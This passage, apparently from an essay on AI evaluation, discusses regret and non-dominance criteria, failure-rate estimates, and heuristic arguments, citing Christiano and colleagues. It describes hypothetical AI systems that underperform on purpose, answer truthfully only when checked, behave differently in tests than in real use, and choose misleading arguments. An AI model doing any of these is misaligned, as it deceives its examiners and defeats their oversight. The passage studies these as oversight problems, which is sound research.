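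None of the criteria determines what a system should value. Accurate forecasts of which compounds are poisonous are as useful to a murderer as to a doctor, and two systems with opposite goals can both be bounded optimal. Better reasoning doesn't close this gap and makes it more dangerous, because a system with bad goals will pursue them more effectively.

The choice of rivals also matters more when a system outperforms its examiners. Suppose the best expert they can find answers 70 percent of a set of hard questions correctly, and the system could answer 95 percent. The system could get only 71 percent right, through carelessness or on purpose, and still have no regret relative to that expert. Efficiency relative to an observer has the same weakness. When examiners can't foresee any errors, the system may be reasoning well, or the examiners may not know enough to spot its mistakes.

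A long record of good behavior only partly addresses the worry about finite times. If a system passes a million independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 3 in a million. That would still allow 3,000 failures over a billion uses. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which may be false if the system can tell the two apart. Christiano and colleagues hope that heuristic arguments could eventually estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for one to occur.

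The hardest problem for a non-dominance criterion is questions whose answers examiners never learn. Christiano and colleagues note that people can measure a language model's truthfulness only as far as they can tell true answers from false ones. Suppose one system always gives its best answer, while another does so only when it expects someone to check and otherwise gives whatever answer people will find most convincing. Their records on the checked questions are identical, so no criterion based on those records can distinguish them. The better a system reasons compared with its examiners, the more of its useful answers go unchecked.

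Consistency checks can catch some false answers, but a capable system could give false answers that are consistent with each other. Proofs are more helpful, because examiners can check a proof that they could not have found themselves. But many important claims, such as that a large neural network will behave safely in unfamiliar situations, may have no proof short enough to find or check.

Heuristic arguments are meant for such claims, but they could mislead an examiner in a way that valid proofs can't. Suppose a quantity is the sum of many positive and negative terms, and an argument correctly computes all the positive ones and none of the negative ones. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether an estimator should accept the resulting total or have to detect the selection. One proposal is to penalise an argument for every computation it contains. This would help people search for good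 arguments, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't stop selective ones from misleading the estimator. The problem would be most serious if examiners had to rely on the system to supply the arguments, because it could then choose which terms to leave out.
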